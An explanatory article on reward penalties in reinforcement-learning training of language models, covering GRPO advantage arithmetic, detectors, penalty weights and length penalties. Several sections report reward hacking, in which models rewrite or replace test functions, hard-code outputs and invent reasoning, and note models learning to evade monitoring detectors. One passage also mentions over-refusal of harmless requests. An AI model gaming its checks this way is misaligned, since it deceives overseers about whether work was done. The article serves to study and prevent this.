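# Adding penalties to a language model's training reward, and why this does not guarantee stable behaviour

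## How a reward trains a language model, and what a penalty adds

A reward penalty is an amount that developers subtract from a language model's training score when its output shows a fault they have specified in advance. The score is used in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model writes its own answers, a program or another model grades them, and the training procedure makes highly graded answers more likely. Developers use this stage to align models with human preferences and to teach them long written reasoning in mathematics and programming, but the grade usually covers only part of what they want. A model graded only on right answers can end up giving them with invented working, in the wrong format, or at several times the necessary length. Subtracting a penalty for each fault is an obvious and common fix, but it is less clear whether this makes the model's behaviour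 dependable.

### Policies and rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the prompt (the user's request) and what it has written so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. Researchers therefore call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Changing the model's behaviour means shifting probability from some responses to others.

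The reward is a number attached to a response. An outcome reward depends only on the final result. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) expresses it as a reward of zero for every token except the last, which carries the grade for the entire response. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used outcome rewards. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box, where a program could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against test cases. The survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) lists low cost and high reliability as the main advantages of such rewards. A process reward also scores the steps of the reasoning, so someone or something must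 judge each step.

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers train a second network, called a learned reward model, to predict how good a response is. DeepSeek trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses, with an earlier model judging which response in each pair was better. It trained another for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, because the team had seen language models find ways to exploit such reward models during large-scale training.

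Checking programs are harder to exploit, but they can also be wrong. Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, audited the code checker used in the study's own experiments and found that it defined one benchmark's test function but never called it, and never ran another benchmark's tests. Three models had trained against that checker and received reward for code that did not solve the problem, and Fetanat dropped them from the study. It therefore helps to distinguish the measured reward, which is the score used in training, from the true objective, which is what the designers want and which the score only partly captures.

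### From scores to behaviour

A reward changes nothing until a training method turns it into an update of the model. The examples here use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well a response ought to score. GRPO replaces that estimate with something much cheaper, the average score of several responses to the same prompt. One round goes like this:

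1. The current policy writes a group of responses to one prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per prompt, DeepSeek-R1 used 16, and Fetanat used 8.
2. The reward function scores each response.
3. The procedure computes each response's advantage, which is how far its score lies above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

   advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

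4. The procedure adjusts the model so that the tokens of responses with a positive advantage become more likely, and those of responses with a negative advantage less likely. A larger advantage gives a stronger push.

Two mechanisms keep step 4 from changing the model too much. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set ratio in a single round. The KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures drift, penalizes the policy for drifting away from a frozen reference copy of the model. Unlike the penalties discussed here, it targets no particular behaviour. "Penalty term" below always means an amount subtracted for a named fault.

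With an outcome reward, every token in a response receives the same advantage. If a response contains nine good steps and one bad one, training reinforces or discourages all ten together. The advantage also depends only on how the response's score compares with the rest of its group, which matters a great deal for penalties. A score of 0.7 earns a positive advantage in a group that averages 0.5 and a negative one in a group that averages 0.85.

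### Four correct answers

Suppose a user asks a mathematics question and requests the answer in a particular format. The policy writes four responses, and all four reach the correct answer:

- A is sound, short and in the requested format.
- B is sound but four times as long.
- C is a guess at the answer, with steps invented to lead up to it.
- D ignores the requested format.

An outcome reward gives each of them 1. The group mean is 1, so every deviation from it is zero, and so is every advantage. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Training on this group therefore does not push the model toward A. Experimenters sometimes have to design tasks to avoid this problem. In a study of simulated agents that must find their way out of a room, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) set a limit of four to seven steps, because the usual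 limit of twenty would have let every attempt succeed and left every group with no training signal.

The problem gets worse when the scores in a group differ. If a fifth response, E, is wrong and scores 0, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so E gets an advantage of −2 and each of the other four gets +0.5. The update reinforces C as strongly as A. Over many groups, whichever kind of correct response the policy already writes most often gets most of the reinforcement.

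Behaviours A, B, C and D are tied because they all earn the same highest reward. Xu (2025), in the theoretical paper *The Policy Cliff*, traces three familiar failures to ties of this kind, where the reward leaves out something the designers want. B is needlessly long reasoning, which researchers often call overthinking. C is spurious reasoning, where the answer is correct but the written reasoning is invalid or did not produce it. D is a failure of instruction adherence, where the model breaks the user's stated constraints, such as format, length or language. A tie means only that the reward does not determine which behaviour the model learns. The model's earlier training may favour long, laborious answers just as easily as lazy ones, so Xu goes a little too far in describing the resulting policy as a "clever slacker" that takes the path of least resistance.

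C is also an example of reward hacking, which means gaining measured reward in a way that does not serve the true objective. C got full marks for a guess, though the marks were supposed to indicate sound reasoning. B fits the label less well, since its extra length was not penalized but earned no reward either. Fetanat cites a stricter definition by Skalse and colleagues from 2022, under which reward hacking occurs when an improvement in the measured reward lowers the true reward.

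*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) reports experiments that rewarded models for avoiding unsupported factual statements. In early runs with an eight-billion-parameter model, responses became much shorter within a few training steps, because writing less was the safest way to avoid unsupported statements. The experimenters kept a check that applies a fixed penalty to any answer too short to judge.

### Subtracting for each fault

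To break the tie between A and the rest, the developers need a detector for each fault: a rule, program or model that decides whether a penalty applies. The penalised reward is then

penalised reward = r − (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ)

where r is the original reward, each d is a detector's verdict (1 if it finds the fault, 0 if not) and each w is the weight of that fault. Take weights of 0.1 for excessive length, 0.3 for invented steps and 0.2 for the wrong format, and assume for now that the detectors make no mistakes. The table gives the result for the four correct responses.

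| Response | Outcome reward | Advantage without penalties | Penalty | Penalised reward | Advantage with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound, short, right format | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | +1.34 |
| B: four times as long | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.45 |
| C: invented steps | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −1.34 |
| D: wrong format | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.45 |

The mean is now 0.85 and the standard deviation is about 0.112, with the squared deviations averaged over the whole group, as in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). A alone now has the highest score, which breaks the tie. C and D get negative advantages even though their answers are correct. *GDEPO* (2026) shows that this can happen whenever developers add other terms to a reward for correctness.

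The update makes B more likely even though the developers penalised it, because its reward of 0.9 is above the group's average. The penalty starts to make B less likely only once C and D have become rare. In a group of just A and B, the average is 0.95 and B's advantage is −1.

If we bring back the wrong answer E, which scores 0 and has no other fault, the mean drops to 0.68 and the advantages become roughly +0.90 for A, +0.62 for B, +0.06 for C, +0.34 for D and −1.92 for E. C is now just above average despite its invented steps. Because training scores each response against the others, a penalty of this size does not discourage spurious reasoning on a prompt that the model often gets wrong, but only reduces how much training encourages it.

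Dividing by the standard deviation has a second effect. When every response in a group is correct, only the ratios between the weights matter. If all three weights are cut to a tenth of their size, the scores of the four correct responses become 1, 0.99, 0.97 and 0.98, but their advantages stay the same, because the spread shrinks by the same factor as the gaps. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, shows the same effect in a group of two, where scores of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 2. Some developers leave the division out, as *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* does. The advantages in the four-response example are then +0.15, +0.05, −0.15 and −0.05, and they shrink when the weights shrink. This is not clearly an improvement, because when Liu and colleagues dropped the division while training a small model to use software tools,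 its correctness rose as before but its format score failed to converge.

Adding the penalties together also loses information about which faults a response had. A response that is both too long and in the wrong format loses 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, the same as C loses for invented steps, so the update treats the two alike. Liu and colleagues propose normalising each reward separately before adding them, to preserve such differences.

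Developers often write a penalty as a bonus for the opposite behaviour. DeepSeek, for instance, added a format reward to its accuracy reward with equal weight. Under GRPO, a bonus and a penalty of the same size have the same effect. Giving 0.2 to every response in the right format, instead of taking 0.2 from every response in the wrong one, raises every score in the group by 0.2, and GRPO removes that increase when it subtracts the group's mean.

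A penalty can also depend on the size of the violation. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains models to imitate human users and penalises responses whose length differs too much from that of the real user's message. The penalty is zero within a tolerance band and grows in proportion to the violation beyond it. It grows more steeply for responses that are too short than for those that are too long, and is capped at 0.25 or 0.40 depending on the domain.

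In every version, the formula uses the detector's output, so a fault the detector misses is not penalized. If C's invented steps are plausible enough to get past the detector, C scores 1 and ties with A again.

### Xu's claim

In a July 2025 paper, Xu describes such penalties as a common practice in the field and lists the same three targets: spurious reasoning, poor instruction adherence and inefficient problem-solving. Xu accepts that these approaches can mitigate specific failures, but writes that they "are inherently reactive and lack a general understanding or guarantee of policy stability".

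A penalty is reactive when it is written in response to a failure that somebody has already seen. Someone had to notice responses like C before adding the weight of 0.3 to the formula, and the formula has no term for faults that nobody has found yet. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single piece of reasoning. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the team added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, and accepted slightly worse performance in return for more readable text. A reactive penalty may still work very well against the failure that prompted it.

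Policy stability means that a small change in the reward produces only a small change in the trained behaviour. Suppose the developers lower the weight on invented steps from 0.3 to 0.29, or replace the detector with one that gives a different result on about one response in a thousand. If the policy is stable, the newly trained model writes nearly the same responses with nearly the same probabilities. If it is unstable, the model may switch to a different kind of response. A guarantee would be a proof that no sufficiently small change can cause such a switch, and successful training runs cannot prove this, however many there are. Xu supports this half of the claim with theorems about what happens to the best policy when responses tie. This half does not depend on the other, because even if developers wrote a penalty before anyone had seen the failure, the policy they trained with it might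 still be unstable.

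## Choosing the detector, the form and the weight of a penalty

In the example with four correct answers, the detectors made no mistakes, the penalties were flat, and the weights were picked for convenience. In practice a developer has to choose the detector, the form and the weight, and these choices depend on one another. The weight a penalty needs depends on how often its detector misses the penalised behaviour, and the training method can cancel the weight's effect entirely.

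### Four kinds of detector

The detector that needs the least computation is a fixed rule. *ReasonXL* (2026), which trains models to reason in German, Italian, Spanish and French, uses one to penalise repetition. A short program looks for sequences of one to five tokens that repeat back to back, any token that makes up more than 15% of a response, and runs of four or more identical characters. Such a rule is fast and always gives the same result on the same text, but it can also penalise repetition that is not a fault. *HAPO* (2025) tested a simpler rule that subtracted the share of a response's tokens that were in repeated three-token sequences. Responses got shorter, but accuracy dropped by roughly 5%, 8% and 9% on three mathematics benchmarks. The researchers suspected that their weight of 1.0 was too high and that longer sequences might work better. Mathematical working often repeats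 the same expression from line to line, so the rule was probably penalising a lot of sound work.

Some faults show up outside the answer itself. If a model working on a coding task has permission to edit the tests as well as its own code, a program can compare the files before and after. In the environment described in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model that hasn't solved the problem can pass only by editing something it should have left alone, so a file comparison catches every cheat. It also flags responses that solve the problem but tamper with the tests anyway, which can be common. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on programming problems with a loophole that let the model's code replace the function that tests it. After training, the model cheated in 79% of responses, and in another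 14% it gave a correct answer but also wrote its own test function.

Developers can have a second language model judge each response for faults that no rule defines, such as invented steps. The judge in *Steering RL Training* was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. During training it caught about 85% to 95% of the cheating responses, but its overall accuracy was only around 50%, so many of its flags must have been false alarms.

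A probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while processing text, instead of the text itself. In the same experiments, the probe was right about 80% of the time during training, and the model did not learn to cheat in any of the runs penalised with it. However, developers usually need examples of a fault before they can train a detector to recognise it. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) build a detector from the internal features of a reward model. They need roughly 100 to 500 responses already known to be hacked, and they acknowledge that this limits the detector's use against failures nobody has anticipated. Their detector scored between 0.86 and 0.91 on three types of reward hacking, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Simple rules scored 0.79 on padded answers, where length is an obvious clue, and only about 0.6 on the other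 two types.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, partly avoided the need for examples. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences, none about programming, in which one sentence described gaming a measure and the other described doing the job properly. They used 60 of the pairs to find the direction in the model's activations that separates the two. Scoring responses along this "shortcut" direction distinguished cheating code from honest code almost perfectly (97, where 50 is guessing). Such a detector is less reactive than the others because its designers need the general idea of a shortcut but not the particular trick. It is still somewhat reactive, since Wu and Tang chose this direction from three candidates after seeing which one tracked real cheating most closely.

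### What false alarms and misses cost

A detector can miss a faulty response, which then keeps its full reward, or wrongly penalise a good one. Because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, a wrongful penalty discourages all the good code along with whatever set off the detector. In *Steering RL Training*, runs with less accurate detectors ended up worse at programming. The experiments also tested screening, which drops flagged responses from training instead of penalising them. At the same detector accuracy, screening reduced programming performance by about 2.3 percentage points less than the penalty did, but it suppressed cheating less well. Even with a perfect detector, cheating under screening rose to 0.9%. Responses that only tried to replace the test function stayed in the training data and became more common.

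Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that accuracy before training is a poor guide for choosing between detectors. They ran each set-up ten times and compared real detectors with simulated ones, made by flipping some of the true labels at random. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real probes and judges that had scored at least as high. A real detector's errors follow a pattern, and training makes the responses that fit the pattern more common, whereas random errors have no pattern for the model to learn. With an ordinary probe or judge, the model still learned to cheat in most penalised runs.

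In the 2025 result, by contrast, a probe with 80% accuracy stopped cheating completely. The results probably differ because the probes were trained on different data. The 2025 probe was trained on responses that exploited this kind of loophole, while the ordinary 2026 probe was trained only on material from other settings. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheating from the same environment, it suppressed cheating again. So far, probes have worked best against failures that developers have already collected examples of, which is what Xu means by "reactive". A developer who relies on a probe should also keep checking it against new responses during training.

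### Flat, graded and floored penalties

A flat penalty subtracts the same amount whenever the detector fires, while a graded one depends on how bad the fault is. *SyncPlan* (2026), which trains a model to coordinate long plans, uses both. A plan that deadlocks loses 1.0 and a plan that refers to something nonexistent loses 0.3. The penalty for malformed instructions is 0.1 times their share of the plan's instructions, so a plan with one malformed instruction in twenty loses 0.005 and an unreadable plan loses the full 0.1. A plan that runs out of time gets no penalty because it has already lost the bonus for success. Grading matters most early in training, when nearly every response has the fault. A flat penalty would then give all of those responses the same score, and the training method could not favour the ones with milder faults.

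A penalty can also apply to a single step instead of the whole response. *DeLoop* (2026) trains agents that tend to repeat the same action. Before training, the agent got stuck in a loop in 57.3% of tasks. Training with one reward for the whole task reduced this only to 47.3%, while penalising each looping action reduced it to 15.0%. Loops also fell, from 65.3% to 24.7%, when the agent's history was shortened by a method not used in training.

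Some developers set a minimum for the total reward. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one competition problem and gave partial credit for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. To stop the model from collecting credit by repeating early steps, they subtracted 0.3 for reasoning in circles without reaching the answer. They subtracted another 0.5 for failing to put the answer in a box, and set the minimum total at zero.

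A response that reaches the first three milestones earns 0.20. If it loops, its reward drops to zero. If it also leaves out the box, its reward stays at zero, although without the floor it would be −0.6. Once a response is at zero, further faults don't lower its reward, so the floor creates a new tie, this time among bad responses, and training treats a response with one fault exactly like a response with two.

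A floor can be useful at a higher value, however. In a second task, where the model had to produce a particular sentence, Clay and colleagues reduced the reward in proportion to any surplus text, but never below 0.5 if the sentence was there. A correct response with surplus text therefore always scored higher than a failure, which is the most important distinction for the reward to preserve. The floor at zero erases some of the less important distinctions.

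### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose that a response earns 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and that cheating always passes. A detector catches a fraction d of cheating responses, and each one it catches loses p. Cheating then earns, on average,

(1 − d) × 1 + d × (1 − p) = 1 − dp

An honest attempt that succeeds with probability q earns q on average. Honesty pays only when

q > 1 − dp

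If the penalty p is 0.5 and the model solves 30% of problems (q = 0.3), cheating earns 0.5 and honest work earns 0.3, even though the detector catches every cheat (d = 1). For honest work to earn more, p has to exceed (1 − q)/d, which is 0.7 here. The table gives the solve rate above which honest work earns more than cheating.

| Penalty p | Detector catches all cheats | Detector catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
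| 0.25 | 75% | 77.5% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 32.5% |
| 1.00 | 0% | 10% |

The same threshold determines the direction of a GRPO update. A group's average score lies between the average for its cheating responses and the average for its honest ones. When 1 − dp is greater than q, cheating responses therefore score above the group's average, and training reinforces them.

If the detector also flags a fraction f of honest attempts, honest work earns q − fp on average, which is more than cheating earns only when q > 1 − (d − f)p. For a given weight p, the penalty's effect depends only on the gap between the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f. If the detector flags honest and cheating responses equally often, the penalty does nothing to favour honest work, whatever its weight.

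In one run in *Steering RL Training*, the penalty was too small to deter cheating. A correct solution earned 3.0, the right format earned another 0.5, and the penalty was 3.0. The simulated detector was 90% accurate. Cheating therefore earned an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, more than the 0.5 for an honest attempt that failed, and the run ended with a high rate of cheating. *Steering RL Training* calculates that a penalty of 4.0 would have lowered the average for cheating to −0.10, but warns that it would also punish honest answers more heavily when they were wrongly flagged.

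Wong and colleagues give an expected reward of about 1.25 for honest attempts in general in the same kind of environment. A solve rate of 35% gives 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 = 1.55, and false alarms on a tenth of the attempts subtract 0.3. At that solve rate, honest attempts earn more reward than cheating. The two earn the same at a solve rate of 20%, which is roughly what the untrained model managed on the training problems in the 2025 experiments, so with that penalty honest attempts had little or no advantage at the start of training.

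The break-even point does not predict what a particular run will do. With a detector that is only 70% accurate, honest work would need a solve rate of 60% to match the reward from cheating, but the one penalised run in which cheating took hold in 2025 had the 90% detector. This is partly because a model has to happen to cheat before training can reinforce it, and the untrained model cheated or tried to in only 0.09% of responses. With three runs per setting, chance also has a large effect on the results.

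Developers can also change q. Wu and Tang gave two small models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, the ability to rewrite their own tests. On medium and hard problems, both models ended up cheating. When easy problems replaced the hard ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer, still turned to cheating. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct responses could count in each training step, from 50 down to 10. Both models switched to cheating sooner when the limit was lower. This is good evidence that how cheating compares with honest work is what matters, and it suggests adding easier problems before raising the penalty's weight.

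An enormous weight makes false alarms more harmful. It can also make the model more likely to learn to evade the detector. Wong and colleagues found this effect when a detector penalizes the model so often or so heavily that its output dominates the reward.

### A test of the break-even rule

Countdown-Code is a good test of this arithmetic because the experimenters can measure cheating exactly. The model gets a few numbers and a target, and has to combine all the numbers into an expression that equals the target. It receives one file with the puzzle and a blank line for the expression, and another with a function that checks the answer. It returns edited versions of both, so it can cheat by changing the puzzle or by making the checking function approve everything. The measured reward depends on the returned checking function, while the true objective is whether the expression solves the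 original puzzle.

Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then added a training stage before reinforcement learning, using about 15,600 worked solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% happened to be cheats. After both stages, one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated on over 96% of puzzles. They tested penalties on this model, the most susceptible one. An honest solution scored 1, a failure 0, and a cheat 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75.

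All three penalties kept cheating below 20%, and larger ones worked better. Even the 0.25 penalty worked, although it should favour honesty only on puzzles that the model solves at least three times in four. An honest solution scores 1 and a cheat scores 0.75, so training reinforces an honest solution more than anything else in its group, and the solve rate q rises. The best version of this model in the study solved about 78% of puzzles, just above the 75% threshold. The remaining cheating may have been on puzzles the model could not solve, where cheating still scores 0.75 and an honest failure scores 0, but this is a guess.

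Any penalty below 1 has this weakness, because cheating still earns more reward than failing honestly. Khalifa and colleagues stayed below 1 because they regard a penalty of exactly 1 as training on the true objective, which normally requires an exact check of every answer. But if a file comparison catches every cheat, a developer could set the penalty at 1 or higher with no extra work.

The penalty also reduced cheating outside the puzzles. The team tested the same model on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, and on LeetCode problems, and had a language model judge what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests had cheated. As the penalty grew, the HumanEval share dropped from 0.38 to 0.15, and the LeetCode share dropped from 0.14 to 0.03. The models cheated on these problems by writing the expected outputs straight into their code rather than by rewriting the tests,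 and the penalty had never targeted this. The result is some evidence that a penalty can suppress more than the failure it targets. But the model still cheated more on HumanEval than it had before any of this training, when the share was only 0.03.

Warning the model in the prompt not to tamper with the tests stopped cheating faster than penalties did, but a strict warning drove the true solve rate on the puzzles to zero, and a milder one left it near 40%. Under penalties, the solve rate recovered and kept rising. (Inoculation prompting, which permits the cheat during training and withdraws the permission afterwards, also held back honest solving early on.) When the 1.2% of examples that contained cheating were removed from the earlier training data, cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the solve rate reached the 78% mentioned above, the best of any method. This requires an exact check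 of every example, but only once. If a fault came from the training data, it seems better to remove it there than to penalise it later.

### When the weight cancels

The break-even rule treats the weight as something the developer controls. Under GRPO this is only partly true because, as the earlier example showed, only the ratios between the weights matter when every answer is correct. A single penalty has no such ratio. Take four correct answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and subtract λ for every thousand tokens. The scores are 1 − λ, 1 − 2λ, 1 − 3λ and 1 − 4λ. Their mean is 1 − 2.5λ and their standard deviation is about 1.118λ, so the shortest answer has an advantage of

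1.5λ / 1.118λ = +1.34

and the others have +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. λ has disappeared. A penalty of 0.1 per thousand tokens and a penalty of 0.0001 produce exactly the same update.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give a formula that covers mixed groups too:

effective weight = chosen weight × (spread of the penalty / spread of the total score)

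When every answer is correct, all of the spread in reward comes from the penalty, and the effective weight is 1 whatever λ the developer chose. If half the answers are wrong, lengths are distributed the same way among right and wrong answers, and λ is 0.01, the spread of the total reward is about 0.5, nearly all of it from correctness, and the effective weight is about 0.022. The same λ is therefore about 45 times as strong on problems the model always gets right as on problems it gets right half the time. A developer who tunes λ on hard problems could get far more pressure than intended once the model improves. This may be one cause of length collapse, where responses become so short that accuracy falls sharply.

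Liu and colleagues propose normalising each reward separately, which avoids this problem. In their example, a group has two responses and there are two yes-or-no rewards. If one response earns neither reward, GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 whether the other response earns one reward or both. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size.) With separate normalisation, a response that earns both rewards gets 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total, while a response that earns only one gets 0.71.

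Developers can then apply the weights after normalising, so that normalising doesn't cancel them. In the group of four correct answers, correctness contributes nothing and a length weight of 0.1 gives advantages of +0.134, +0.045, −0.045 and −0.134. The method then rescales all the advantages in a training batch together, which keeps their proportions the same. In mathematics training with a limit on length, the method achieved up to 6.3% higher accuracy than GRPO on a competition benchmark with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and up to 2.3% higher with a four-billion-parameter one. It also kept more of the responses short.

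Separate normalisation penalises a flagged response most heavily when flags are rare. If a detector flags one response in a group of sixteen, that response lies 3.87 standard deviations from the group average, whereas it would lie only 1 away if the detector had flagged half the group. This is a problem when the model is good and the detector is mediocre, because many of the rare flags will be false alarms.

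Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, a model often pursues the easy one regardless of their weights. They suggest making the easy reward conditional on meeting the harder goal, for instance by rewarding a short response only if it is also correct. In their experiments, this worked better than giving the harder goal a larger weight.

### Penalising only above-average scores

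Wu and Tang penalise a response according to its shortcut score, the internal measure described earlier. They convert the score to z, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the group's average, and then reduce the reward r in one of two ways:

- additive: r − α × max(z, 0)
- multiplicative: r × (1 − α × s(z)) if z is above 0, and r otherwise

Here α is the weight and s(z) is a curve that rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1.

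Advantage Modification, despite its name, changes the reward before GRPO computes the advantages. Suppose a group has two honest and two cheating responses, and all four pass and earn a reward of 3.5. If the penalty were applied after normalisation, the cheating responses would get negative advantages but the honest ones would stay at zero. Applying the penalty before normalisation also lowers the group's average reward, so the honest responses get positive advantages and training reinforces them.

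The penalty applies only to above-average shortcut scores because a two-sided version would give a bonus to every response with a below-average score. The model could then earn reward by lowering its shortcut score without solving anything.

The table shows the results for both models after training with write access to the tests. The weight α was 2. Each model attempted the LeetCode problems without access to the tests, so cheating could not raise its solve rate.

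| Method | Phi-4-mini: cheating | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: cheating | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Additive | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplicative | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

Wu and Tang attribute the gap between the two forms to the multiplicative one concentrating on high-reward responses, and the reward arithmetic is consistent with this. An honest attempt that runs but fails the tests gets a reward of 0.5. With α = 2 and z = 1, a cheat gets 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 under the additive form, which is still more than the honest attempt, but about −1.6 under the multiplicative form. With α = 1, the multiplicative form would leave the cheat at about 0.94, again above 0.5, and Phi-4-mini still cheated 84.0% of the time at that setting. Raising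 α above 2 brought little further improvement with the multiplicative form, while the additive form began to reduce accuracy at α = 5.

The judge did nearly as well as the best internal method when prompted only to check whether a response seemed to exploit the evaluator. For many developers, a judge will be the easier option.

A penalty based on a relative score falls on some honest responses, because some score above average even in a group where nobody cheats. Even so, the multiplicative form barely changed accuracy in training without any loophole, where Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of problems with it and 15.2% without it. Perhaps these penalties hit honest answers more or less at random, adding noise without favouring any particular behaviour.

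### Letting the weight adjust itself

Instead of choosing a weight, a developer can choose how much of a fault to tolerate and let the training procedure find the weight. After each batch, it updates the weight like this:

new weight = max(0, old weight + step size × (measured rate − permitted rate))

If 5% of responses break a rule and the limit is 1%, the penalty's weight rises. When the rate drops below 1%, the weight falls and training can focus on the main task. Beigi and colleagues compare the mechanism to a thermostat.

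Under GRPO, an adjustable weight needs the same correction as a fixed one, which is to normalise each part of the reward before adding the parts together. If they are added first, they share one standard deviation, so raising the weight on one rule also changes the influence of every other rule and of the main reward. In one test by Girgis and colleagues, an agent crossed a ten-by-ten grid with limits of 1% on stepping in lava and on letting its battery run low. The weights behaved more steadily when each part was normalised first.

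Automatically adjusting a penalty's weight to keep a behaviour within a set limit does not clearly beat a well-chosen fixed weight. Beigi and colleagues tried both on models that had learned to exploit a reward model. With neither method, the measured reward exceeded the true reward by 1.86, and the model refused 23.4% of harmless requests. A fixed penalty reduced these figures to 0.41 and 8.2%, and a limit reduced them to 0.45 and 8.8%. The limit is easier for a developer to choose, however, because "no more than 1% of responses" is easier to interpret than "a weight of 0.3".

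Beigi and colleagues also write that the limit is guaranteed once training has converged. The guarantee applies only to the rate of faults the detector measures. If the detector catches only half the cases, a measured rate of 1% means a real rate of 2%. The gap widens if the model learns to write faulty responses that the detector misses. The measured rate then falls, and the procedure lowers the penalty's weight while the problem is growing.

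### A guarantee that penalties cannot use

There is a way to add terms to a reward with a proof that the best policy will not change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the text so far. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

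F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount on later rewards. With γ = 1, the potential of every intermediate state comes in once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the sum over a whole response is just the potential of the end minus the potential of the start. If all finished responses have a potential of zero, every response to a prompt gains or loses the same amount, and their ranking stays as it was. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other kind of added reward can make an inferior policy come out best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

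A penalty term has to change which answers score best, so it cannot be potential-based. In the four-answer example, the sound answer A and the answer with invented steps, C, tie at 1. A potential-based term would add the same amount to both and leave them tied. The penalty of 0.3 breaks the tie because it does not apply equally to both, so the theorem does not cover it.

Developers can still get a weaker assurance by keeping penalties small. If a correct answer scores 1 before penalties and its penalties always total less than 1, every correct answer still scores higher than every wrong one. The weights in the example add up to 0.6, so they meet this condition. The assurance applies to finished responses but not to methods, which may succeed only some of the time. A long method that succeeds 90% of the time and always incurs a length penalty of 0.2 averages 0.7, while a short method that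 succeeds 80% of the time with no penalty averages 0.8. Cheating should be an exception to the limit on penalties, because the measured success is false. Its penalty should be at least 1 so that cheating does not score higher than an honest failure.

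## Penalising length to cut wasted reasoning

Developers pay for every token, but an outcome reward ignores length, so a model's answers can grow or shrink during training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics with GRPO. Its answers on the MATH-500 benchmark grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens, while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. Its answers to harder problems from AIME 2024, an American competition, shrank from 13,213 to 11,079 tokens. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that training on questions about audio clips with only an outcome reward shrank the written reasoning to almost nothing.

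### Asking for a number of tokens

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, made length part of the user's request. They added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each problem and trained with

reward = correctness − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

Missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction lowers the reward by 0.3. This weight determines how length trades off against success. If the user asks for 500 tokens, a method that always works but takes 2,500 gets a reward of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, the same as the average for a 500-token method that works 40% of the time. A correct answer more than 3,333 tokens off target scores below zero, lower than a wrong answer of exactly the right length. L1 therefore breaks the rule of keeping penalties below 1, though only for extreme mismatches.

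Aggarwal and Welleck trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model for 700 steps, with requested lengths drawn at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens. They then trained it for another 120 steps to produce L1-Max, which treats the requested length as a maximum. The reward for L1-Max multiplies correctness by a factor that is 0.5 for an answer exactly at the limit, rises towards 1 for shorter answers and falls towards 0 for longer ones.

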